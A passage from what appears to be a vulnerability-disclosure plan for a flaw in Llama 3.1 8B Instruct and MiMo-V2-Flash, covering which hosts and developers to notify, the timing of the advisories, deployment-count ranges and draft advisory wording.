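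The hosts should be notified next, on the same day. OpenRouter's page for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Meta*, lists four companies that serve the model there (DeepInfra, Groq, Amazon Bedrock and CoreWeave). One of them handles 72.4% of the tokens and another 20.1%, so replies from those two would cover over nine tenths of this traffic. All four should still be told at once, because OpenRouter's automatic fallbacks can move traffic from one host to another.

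Two companies outside that list also need a message. Featherless AI hosts the model, and its catalogue had 2,563 Llama 3.1 models of all sizes in March, so it could check many derivatives for the author. Nvidia lists the model as *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* in its own catalogue, whose users may never visit Meta's repository.

Llama's license also makes it easier to find products that use the model. Anyone who distributes a product or service containing Llama must display the words "Built with Llama" on a related website, in the interface or in the documentation. A web search for that phrase should turn up companies to ask, although it won't show which Llama model they use, and some companies surely ignore the rule. Featherless AI lists MiMo-V2-Flash under the MIT license, a permissive license with no such requirement.

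For MiMo, the author should write to Xiaomi first and attach the test results for its current model. Xiaomi automatically moved all its MiMo-V2-Flash customers to another model in June, so it could presumably do the same for a flawed successor. Novita AI should know which of its customers kept MiMo-V2-Flash on private GPUs. These customers are among the few operators of the model that anyone could identify, and no public count would include them after June 17. Featherless AI listed MiMo-V2-Flash in March and should say whether it still serves the model.

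### Public notices and timing

Hugging Face should put a notice on both developers' model pages and on the known copies. Ollama and LM Studio are the runners to ask about Llama. For MiMo, vLLM is a better choice, because an operator with four H200s may well have followed vLLM's guide. Positron AI, basecompute and mradermacher should add notices to their repositories. Positron AI's copy of Llama had 421 downloads in a month, and people who got the model there or from Ollama may not be on Meta's contact list.

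The advisories for the two models should appear on the same day. If the one for Llama came out first, attackers could try the same method on MiMo.

If the flaw harms people in ordinary use, both advisories should come out as soon as the tests finish, without waiting for any host to reply. If an attacker has to trigger it, a short private period with a fixed end date is reasonable. Seven days seems a fair limit, since Novita AI gave its customers that much notice to move off MiMo-V2-Flash in a routine retirement.

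### Decisions that hold across the range

Llama needs a public advisory whether it has 40,000 deployments or 10 million, because nobody could contact even 40,000 operators individually. MiMo needs one too because, although someone could phone 90 operators, no complete list of them exists. The hosts, the developers and the order of contact are also the same at both ends of each range.

The amount of help to offer afterwards does depend on the number. If 1% of Llama's operators send a question, the author will receive 400 messages at the low end and 100,000 at the high end. Letting operators check their own files is a sensible way to prepare for the high end. Positron AI publishes the SHA-256 hashes of the four weight files it copied from Meta, and the advisory can include the same hashes, along with those of the most popular conversions.

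The author should also ask Meta how many distinct accounts and addresses were behind Llama's downloads. The answer would help replace r, the weakest assumption in the Llama estimate. If it settled r completely, the range would narrow from a factor of 250 to a factor of 10, with the remaining uncertainty coming from f. This wouldn't change any of the decisions above, so publication shouldn't wait for it. Only the test of the related models, above all MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, is worth a day's delay, because it could add a service with more than a million users to the warning or remove Xiaomi's current customers from it.

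### Wording for the advisory

An advisory should give the range without the middle value. News reports would probably repeat 500,000 on its own, as they did with the 300,000 exposed Ollama servers, and readers would take it for a count. For Llama, the statement could read:

> We estimate that between 40,000 and 10 million installations run Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or a direct conversion of it. We made this estimate on December 5, 2026, from 9,964,625 Hugging Face downloads in the 30 days to January 31, 2026. The range is wide because we had to assume how many downloads were repeats and how many installations got their files elsewhere. The estimate leaves out fine-tuned versions, and we don't know how many people use the model through hosting companies or other products. If your files match the hashes below, your copy has the flaw.

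The version for MiMo has to explain that the main service has closed:

We estimate that between 90 and 8,800 private installations ran MiMo-V2-Flash in April 2026. We calculated this on December 5, 2026, from 442,000 monthly Hugging Face downloads on April 15 and our own assumptions about repeat downloads and the cost of running the model. We don't know how many of these installations remain. Xiaomi stopped serving the model in June 2026. Our test results for its successors, MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, are below.
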